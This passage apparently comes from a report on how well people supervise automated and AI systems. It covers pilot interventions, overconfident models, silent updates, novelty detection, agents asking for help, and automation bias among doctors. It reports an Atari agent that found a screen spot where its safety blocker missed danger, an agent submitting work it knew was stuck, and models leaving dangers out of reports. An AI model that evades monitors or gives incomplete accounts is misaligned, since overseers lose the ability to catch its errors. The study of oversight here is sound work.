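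Successes like this are common. In 2013 a joint working group of the FAA and the airline industry reported in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. Holbrook and colleagues at NASA used the figure in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). Airlines made about 244 million jet flights worldwide from 2007 to 2016 and had 388 accidents. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of those flights, they did so about 49 million times. Even if human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, pilots managed about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident involving human error.

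That ratio overstates how often pilots prevent accidents, because most malfunctions are minor and many of these flights would have landed safely if the crew had done nothing. Even if only one malfunction in 10,000 would have led to an accident without the crew, pilots prevented about 4,900 accidents in ten years, more than twelve times the number that happened. Nobody knows the true fraction, because airlines and regulators have studied failures much more closely than successes. Holbrook and colleagues argue for collecting data on what people do when things go right.

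The supervision this figure covers is also unusually well supported. Two pilots share the work, so one can fly while the other reads a checklist. They regularly practise emergencies in a simulator, and they do part of the work themselves on nearly every flight. Most malfunctions set off an alert for which the manufacturer has written a procedure. An aircraft at cruising height is also minutes from the ground, whereas a car at 70 mph may be two seconds from the vehicle in front.

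A driver supervising a car has none of this support, and a remote assistant has only some of it. Much of the support also depends on someone having foreseen the fault, so the 20% figure applies mostly to known malfunctions and is weaker evidence about novel situations.

The earlier Lion Air crew faced a problem closer to a real novelty, since Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manuals. They also had help from a third, off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit. After switching off the stabiliser motor, the captain switched it back on to see what would happen. The nose began to drop again almost at once, so he switched the motor off for good. He had enough height and time to test his diagnosis this way.

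## What do open-world learning systems add to the difficulty?

Learning systems are harder to supervise than fixed-rule automation, mainly because nobody can tell the supervisor in advance where they will fail. They can also be very confident when wrong, change suddenly with an update, and produce more output than a person can read. Some now ask for help when they are stuck, and the best do this much more reliably than models from early 2026, but they can only ask about problems they have detected.

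### Limits that nobody has written down

An ordinary autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote. The pilots' manuals for the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft did not describe MCAS, but Boeing could have explained in a paragraph when the system would move the stabiliser. The developers of a learned system choose its training data and learning method, and the resulting behaviour depends on up to trillions of numbers. No one can read those numbers as rules, so no one could write a similar paragraph about when a learned system will act.

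Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?* that developers can't foresee every situation on the road, whether or not the car uses learned models. Learned models add two problems. Engineers can't inspect the models' inner workings as they would other components, and a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal. A car that has handled many roadworks may therefore fail at the next because of a detail that no human driver would care about.

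The supervisor has to learn the system's limits from experience, which is slow when failures are rare. Someone who has watched a system handle 300 similar cases without a failure can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 1% of the time. Even that assumes future cases will resemble past ones, which is no longer true when a novelty appears.

### Confident mistakes

Unknown limits matter more when systems stay confident near them. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six AI companies and examined 167 wrong answers that came with a stated confidence. The confidence was about 80 out of 100 or higher in 120 of them (72%) and below 50 in only 15. A supervisor who reviewed only answers below 80 would have missed nearly three quarters of these errors.

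OpenAI's model stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's was only mildly overconfident, even when the evidence was hard to find. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that for five of six leading models, stated confidence either didn't help predict whether an answer was right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. High confidence mostly indicated which model had answered. The paper's task was unusual, and models may judge their own answers better in routine work.

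Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, let ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved geometry problems that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its average estimate was 62%, and it settled about 10%. This method exaggerates overconfidence, because choosing problems by the model's own estimates favours those where it has overestimated its chances. However, the same selection effect occurs whenever an agent decides for itself which tasks it can do without asking.

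### Updates make the supervisor's knowledge out of date

A supervisor learns from experience roughly where a system is weak, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is more accurate overall but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The accuracy figures below come from the paper, and the other figures are invented.

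| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 98% |
| Errors per 1,000 patients | 50, all on younger patients | 20, all on elderly patients |
| Errors the doctor catches | 40 | 0 |
| Errors that affect patients | 10 | 20 |

The AI makes 60% fewer errors, yet twice as many get past the doctor.

Bansal and colleagues tested this effect with paid online workers, who judged whether each of 150 objects was defective. Accepting the AI's advice earned four cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead get the correct answer another way, for no gain or loss. Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. People did worse than with no update when the new version made new kinds of error, but better when it only removed old errors.

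The damage was partly temporary, since the workers began to learn the new pattern. But they found out after every decision whether the AI had been right, and few real supervisors get such quick feedback.

Later research suggests that people are slow to adjust their trust in an AI. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found signs that users react too little to both an AI's successes and its failures, so their estimate of its accuracy lags behind its actual accuracy. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse.

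Supervisors may not know that a system has been updated. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that sell access to AI models. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, which helps customers who want to stay with one. But many customers use a general name, and only two of the companies publish a list of which version each name currently refers to. DeepSeek used one name for ten releases in nineteen months, although its release notes recorded them.

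Companies can also change the instructions and filters around a model without changing the model. Abraham and Bucknall found no company that lets outsiders verify that the system they are using is the one covered by the company's published safety tests.

Retraining can change parts of a model's behaviour that nobody meant to change. Fixed-rule automation also changes, as when Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX, but an engineer can list what a new rule does.

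### More output than a person can read

If an AI agent writes 50 words a second and its supervisor reads four, the supervisor can read 8% of the output. Without a good way to choose which 8%, even a fully attentive supervisor will notice at most about 8% of the errors that only reading would reveal. With ten such agents, the figure falls below 1%.

Supervisors therefore often rely on a report written by the system, which can leave out what they most need to know. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 short descriptions of chest scans. Each description mentioned a nodule (a small spot in the lung) and a serious danger, such as a collapsed lung under pressure.

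| Instruction | Share of reports that mentioned the danger |
|---|---|
| Report all clinically significant findings | About 100% |
| Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule | 8% to 53%, depending on the model |
| Report only the nodule and nothing else | 0% |

The last result is hardly surprising, because the models were following an instruction. The result for the work-up request is more worrying, because a doctor might well make that request and it doesn't forbid the model to mention anything else.

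Shin also tested three more powerful models on 24 of the descriptions. Under the two narrow instructions, GPT-5 never mentioned the danger, though it gave few usable answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, even when the instructions said that mentioning it would count as failure. So models don't always omit the danger, but a supervisor would need to know which kind of model wrote the report.

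A doctor who reads such a report instead of the scan also lacks the cue. The report covers the nodule properly, as 91% of reports did in the main experiment, and nothing in it suggests that anything is missing. The doctor would recognise a collapsed lung on the scan at once but has no reason to think of one. The doctor's check then fails in the same cases as the machine's, so the two are not independent.

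Looking at the scan would help, but a doctor with the same narrow question may miss the same thing. Shin cites an experiment in which researchers added a picture of a gorilla to scans, and 83% of the radiologists searching them for nodules failed to report it.

A second AI model can restore the missing information if it sees the original material. Shin gave a second model the scan description and the first model's report, and asked it to flag any dangerous omission. It caught all 24 dangerous omissions. It also raised three false alerts on 24 harmless descriptions, or about 12%. These were minor objections to the report, not invented dangers, so a doctor could probably dismiss them quickly. But if one scan in 100 contained a hidden danger, there would still be about twelve false alerts for each real one. Because the samples are small, the true rate of false alerts could be anywhere from about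 3% to 32%.

### Can the system call for help?

If a system could detect that a situation was unfamiliar, an ability researchers call novelty detection, it could stop and call its supervisor. The supervisor would then no longer have to find the problem alone.

A simple way to detect unfamiliar images uses the scores that an image classifier already computes. The classifier scores each kind of object it was trained to recognize and chooses the kind with the highest score. If even that score is low, the image resembles nothing in the training data, and the system can flag it.

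Dietterich argues that such a network detects only "the absence of familiarity". It would classify an elephant with wings as an elephant, because the trunk and ears produce a high score and the wings don't lower it. An ordinary elephant half hidden behind a tree might get a low score and trigger a false alarm.

In the tests Dietterich reviewed in 2024, methods of this kind scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a detector's novelty ratings for familiar and novel images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar images would flag about a third of novel ones at the top of that range and about 7% at the bottom. Newer models represent images better, so these figures are out of date, but designers still have to choose between missed novelties and false alarms.

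When a change lasts, a detector can collect more evidence before raising an alarm, which reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose a detector flags 5% of familiar images, and 50% of images after a real change.

| The system calls for help after | Average images between false alarms | Average images before it detects a real change |
|---|---|---|
| One suspicious image | 20 | 2 |
| Two in a row | 420 | 6 |
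| Three in a row | 8,420 | 14 |

An insect survey can tolerate 14 wrong labels, but the first mistake may destroy a car on a flooded street. The figures also hold only if each image is independent of the last. A shadow that looks strange in one camera frame will look strange in the next, so waiting a few frames helps less than the table suggests.

### What SAIL-ON found

The DARPA programme on novelty, called SAIL-ON, measured both delays and false alarms. Ten teams built agents, and six others devised the hidden novelties. Holder and colleagues list eight types, with examples from chess:

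| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece removes the capturing player's own piece |
| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
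| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

In each trial, an agent played a series of games, and at some point the evaluators introduced a novelty without announcing it. They counted how many more games the agent played before reporting it, and recorded how often an agent reported a novelty before there was one. To measure how well the agent coped, they compared its results after the novelty was introduced with a standard agent's results before then.

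How well an agent coped with novelties did not depend directly on how accurately it detected them. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports on a Monopoly-playing agent that won 76% of games when nothing changed. With one group of difficult novelties, it won 82% of games, although its detection accuracy was only 32%. With another group, its accuracy was 48%, but it won only 29% of games.

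An agent can cope with a change it hasn't detected if its strategy never relied on the thing that changed. But an agent that misses such a change may also miss one that makes it fail, so a record of coping well is weak evidence that it will ask a supervisor for help when it can't cope.

A test that rewards only success encourages an agent to carry on in every situation. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a SAIL-ON military scenario in which an agent could earn half marks by detecting the novelty and aborting the mission. To maximise its score, the agent should then abort whenever its chance of success is below 50%. If failure could kill people, aborting would have to earn more than half marks.

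### Agents that learn when to ask

Present-day AI agents can ask questions in plain language, but they also need to ask them at the right time. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps created by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" did not define "quick". Agents usually found the gaps only after starting work, and they could ask a simulated person who knew the answers.

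When given all the information, four leading models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks. When they had to decide whether to ask for it, they solved 4% to 24%. OpenAI's models rarely asked and worked from wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more on the database tasks, though many of its questions were too broad to help.

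Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions by rewarding it for each question about a real gap and penalising it for irrelevant ones. The model also solved more tasks, and training on database work improved its questions in programming too.

Commercial models have since improved too. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6.

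This is progress on a problem that matters to supervisors, but the test is easier than working in an open world. Every task has gaps, the instructions mention that someone can help, and that person immediately gives the correct answer. So the scores don't measure how often an agent would interrupt people when nothing is missing, or how well it would do when the user doesn't know the answer either.

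Agents that operate phones and computers also have to recognise from the screen when to ask the user a question. In *VeriOS*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) had agents sort screenshots into normal situations and four kinds in which the agent should ask, such as a system fault or an action that would reveal the user's location. Existing agents classified 47% to 61% of the screenshots correctly, and one trained for the task classified 80% correctly.

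There is also a theoretical limit on how rarely a system can safely ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that must avoid irreparable mistakes over many rounds and can consult a mentor. Its chances of surviving each round multiply, so a learner with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

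"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern the learner can learn, it can ask less and less often and still do almost as well as the mentor. Whether an open-world system can safely ask less often therefore depends on how far old answers apply to new situations.

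### The labour of supervising a learner

A system that learns by trial and error needs supervision while it learns, because it may have to make a harmful mistake before it can learn to avoid it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent such mistakes in three Atari games. A person watched the agent play at reduced speed and blocked any action that would lead to an outcome the researchers had defined as catastrophic. After about four and a half hours, a second program trained on the person's decisions took over.

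In two of the games, this prevented every catastrophe. In the third, Road Runner, it only reduced the death rate to a fiftieth. An earlier version of the blocking program had failed in that game. The agent could score more points by dying and repeating the first level, and after 16 million frames it found a place on the screen where the program didn't detect the danger.

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour as

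labour = time per judgement × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

The table applies this to the game of Pong, where the forbidden outcome was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen.

| | Untrained agent | Agent that already avoids most catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 0.8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Observations per catastrophe | 166 | 100,000 |
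| Catastrophes needed | 120 | 120 |
| Human labour | About 4 hours | About 110 days |

The 110 days of supervision are round the clock, so teaching one very simple rule takes more than 330 eight-hour shifts. Faster judgements would reduce this time only to a limited extent, because Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least a tenth of a second for each. The safer the agent already is, the longer a person must watch to collect enough examples of danger.

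They suggested ways to reduce the labour, such as seeking out catastrophes early and calling the person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar situation. The second relies on novelty detection, and they note that the detector must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

More recent systems automate part of the intervention. *UniIntervene* (2026) tested an automatic helper on five tasks with a real robot arm. The helper cut human interventions by 57% and raised the average success rate by 8.6% compared with an earlier method. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), the helper learns alongside the robot, and a person can still override both for safety.

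These figures count the steps in which a person controls the robot. Most of the labour in the Atari estimate was watching, and a person who may need to override a robot still has to watch it. So a supervisor may save much less than 57% of their time.

Human corrections are also less reliable than assumed in the Atari experiment. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned, and their corrections were better than the robot's own action only 52% to 70% of the time. These supervisors were mostly trying to improve clumsy movements, though, and people may do better at stopping an obvious disaster.

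### Do newer models remove the problem?

An optimist can reply that these difficulties belong to an earlier generation of AI, since general-purpose models handle unfamiliar work far better than the systems in SAIL-ON or the Atari experiments. The evidence for rapid improvement is strong. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rise from 2.5% at the index's launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Scale Labs later listed 21% for Claude Opus 5.5.

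A system with broad knowledge encounters fewer unfamiliar situations, so it makes fewer errors for a supervisor to catch. Broad knowledge also makes it easier for the system to ask useful questions, as the HiL-Bench scores suggest, and Claude Opus 4.8's results show that a capable model can mention a danger nobody asked about. If harmful errors become rare enough, the system and supervisor together can be safer even when the supervisor is much weaker.

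But the same models were often overconfident in the 2026 tests, and developers still can't specify the models' limits. As agents become more capable, the volume of their output may become harder to manage, because people give them longer tasks and run more of them at once. The freelance index also gives no credit to an agent that correctly reports it can't do a job, so a supervisor can't tell from a rising score whether the remaining failures are easy to spot.

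Frequent updates make rare failures especially hard to learn from. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 tasks, and its supervisor carefully checks 20 tasks a day. The supervisor will see a failure about once every 50 working days. DeepSeek released new versions under the same name every two months on average. At that rate, the supervisor will see about one failure per version, too few to learn where that version is weak.

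## Does a well-informed supervisor do better?

A well-informed supervisor catches more of a machine's errors, but some kinds of information help much more than others. Experience with the task clearly helps, although in one experiment very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice. Explanations of a machine's answers often make people more willing to accept them, even when they are wrong.

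A supervisor can be well informed in four ways: being expert in the task, knowing how the system fails, seeing what it is doing and its level of confidence, and keeping in practice. Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. The doctor is usually a human in the loop, who sees the machine's advice and makes the final decision.

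### Expertise in the task

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was an AI's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
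|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced group did more than twice as well as the inexperienced one. A hospital that tested only cases with correct suggestions would therefore see no reason to prefer an experienced radiologist.

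These figures don't measure how often radiologists would miss a real product's errors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that real products make far fewer errors and that no patient depended on these readings. Rarer errors would probably be harder to catch, while responsibility for a patient might make radiologists more careful. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the first column includes the benefit of correct advice. The gap between the columns therefore overstates how much wrong advice worsened the radiologists' performance compared with reading alone.

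Experience gave even better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study of nine people reading brain scans. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% clear without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% clear either way. Each group contributed only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on the very experienced readers.

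Expertise seems to help less against silent failures, where the AI overlooks something and marks nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from Britain's breast screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they caught 71% when working without it and 39% when working with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that they looked at those cancers less often and for less time. The study was small and contained an unusually high share of errors, but the readers were professionals who could find most of these cancers unaided.

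Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may be harder to resist than a number or a mark on a scan. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then let them change their answers after seeing a language model's answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases (65%). It may have helped that they answered before seeing the model's answer, a step that busy supervisors often skip.

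Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experts rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced programmer works in an unfamiliar language. A novelty may put a supervisor in the same position.

### Knowing how the system fails

Warning people that a system makes mistakes does little by itself. The students in the flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues knew their computer aid was imperfect, yet they usually followed its wrong instructions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, cites similar evidence that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

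A longer course doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. That group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

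Physicians given only sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those given flawed advice in half their cases did so in 76.1%. The second figure understates the effect of flawed advice because it includes the three cases where the advice was sound. If the second group matched the first on those cases, it got only about 62% right on the flawed ones, nearly a third fewer correct diagnoses than with sound advice. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

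Experiencing an automated system's failures gets people to check its advice more than hearing about them does. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but this did not necessarily stop them from following a wrong diagnosis.

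It matters whether people learn to spot a particular failure or learn a general habit of checking. Trainers can demonstrate only the failures they know about, which was Bainbridge's objection to relying on simulators. A habit of checking might carry over to failures nobody has seen, and the 2008 result gives some reason for hope. But the habit could fade if people check for months and find nothing wrong.

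### Explanations and confidence displays

If a system explains its answer, a supervisor might spot a flaw in its reasoning. According to RSNA, the North American radiologists' society, Dratsch made a related proposal after the mammogram experiment, which was to show how probable each output is and teach users how the system reasons.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. The radiologists worked either alone or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice.

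| Advice | Accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when it showed step-by-step reasoning as when it gave hardly any explanation. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that such reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. Radiologists still did better with this format after the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, but not when the researchers looked only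 at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. So the reasoning may have improved decisions, but probably not by helping radiologists reject bad advice.

Radiologists did worst with the list of five diagnoses, even though doctors are used to weighing alternatives this way. They often accepted the first item on the list when it was wrong. Part of the difference may come from the cases, since GPT-4's mistakes varied by format.

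Other studies suggest that explanations are weak protection against bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In another, by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that showing physicians a model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of its biased answers, but this estimate is extremely imprecise.

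Citations had a similar effect in the dermatology experiment. The physicians had to judge whether each source supported the model's answer. When they were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign citations at random, so physicians already persuaded by the model's answer may have judged the sources more generously.

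Yet the physicians had good reason to take citations seriously. When most of the physicians who rated the sources thought at least one supported the model's answer, the model was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. A supervisor who relies on this cue will make fewer mistakes overall, but will be most likely to accept a wrong answer when it comes with a convincing source.

Showing supervisors an AI's confidence can help if the confidence figure is informative. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of the advice for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage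 points higher than the other half, though the true gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. If the whole gain came from the three cases with flawed advice, the gain on those cases was about 15 points.

The researchers based the traffic-light rating on the average judgement of three language models from different families, not on ChatGPT's own, so it was in effect a second opinion. Showing ChatGPT's own confidence might have helped much less, since wrong answers often come with high confidence. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the rating from that of the benchmark figure. In an unfamiliar situation, three models trained on similar data could all make the same mistake and produce a green light.

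### Does the skill last?

An expert supervisor may lose their skill by leaving the work to a machine. The best-known evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the screen. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which the software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

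A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). A decline remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. They told The Hospitalist that each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the decline.

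The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Sánchez notes that the patients, the season or a wider trend may have changed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. The drop was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, which surprised the researchers. This could partly be chance, since an unusually good three months will often be followed by a more ordinary period.

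Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor who expects the software to mark growths may search less carefully when it is off, and could recover quickly after a reminder. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to forget how to recognise a growth.

A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

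| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. The apparent lasting gain in their later figure almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the procedures. Among the experienced doctors, the results are still consistent with a fall of about five percentage points. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could miss a decline in detecting small ones.

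Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after the software is gone. That would reassure a hospital that stops using AI, but a supervisor normally keeps using the system.

AI may help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later had better results, though the study compared only six doctors and used existing records.

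None of these studies tests the situation that worries critics most. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and never writes one. The doctors in the colonoscopy studies still guided the camera and searched the bowel themselves. People who hand over a whole task for years get far less practice and may lose more skill.

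### The MASAI trial

The best evidence for pairing experts with AI comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10.

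| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The cancers found between screenings matter most here because they include those that screening missed. If the radiologists had relied on the AI so much that they overlooked more cancers than before, the rate of these cancers should have risen. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) decided in advance to accept AI support if it raised this rate by less than 20%. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reports that the rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a range of uncertainty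 from 35% lower to 18% higher. So the trial shows that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

It isn't yet clear how much the extra detection helps women. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 turned up before the next screening. Some of the other additional cancers might have surfaced years later, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

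MASAI tested the radiologists and the AI together, so its results don't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. It shows that experts can work well with a real AI whose errors are much rarer than those in the planted-error experiments. But mammograms from one national programme are nearly a closed world. The radiologists faced the same narrow question each time, and no vehicle or agent was acting while they thought.

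### When the pair beats the better partner

Across many tasks, people with AI usually do better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments, using standard deviations to make different tasks comparable. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

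The outcome depended on who was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

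Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. People who are hardly better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule, so they replace some good answers with bad ones. Bainbridge similarly doubted whether people can check decisions that they could not make as well themselves.

Doctors, too, can perform worse than the AI they supervise. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. As models improve, more supervisors will be in this position.

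The pattern has held for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the close agreement with the earlier analysis makes a large mistake less likely.

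The two analyses differ on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when they saw explanations of its answers. That gain is relative to people working alone, so it could arise because explanations lead people to accept more answers from an AI that is usually right. The gain doesn't show that people reject more wrong answers.

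These averages don't settle whether supervision works as a safeguard, because they generally don't give extra weight to catastrophic errors. A supervisor who overrules ten correct decisions and stops one fatal one has lowered the accuracy but may have made the system safer. People may also be better than the AI in unfamiliar cases, even if they are worse on average. To benefit from that, supervisors would have to recognise those cases and leave the AI's other decisions alone.

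### What raises the interception rate?

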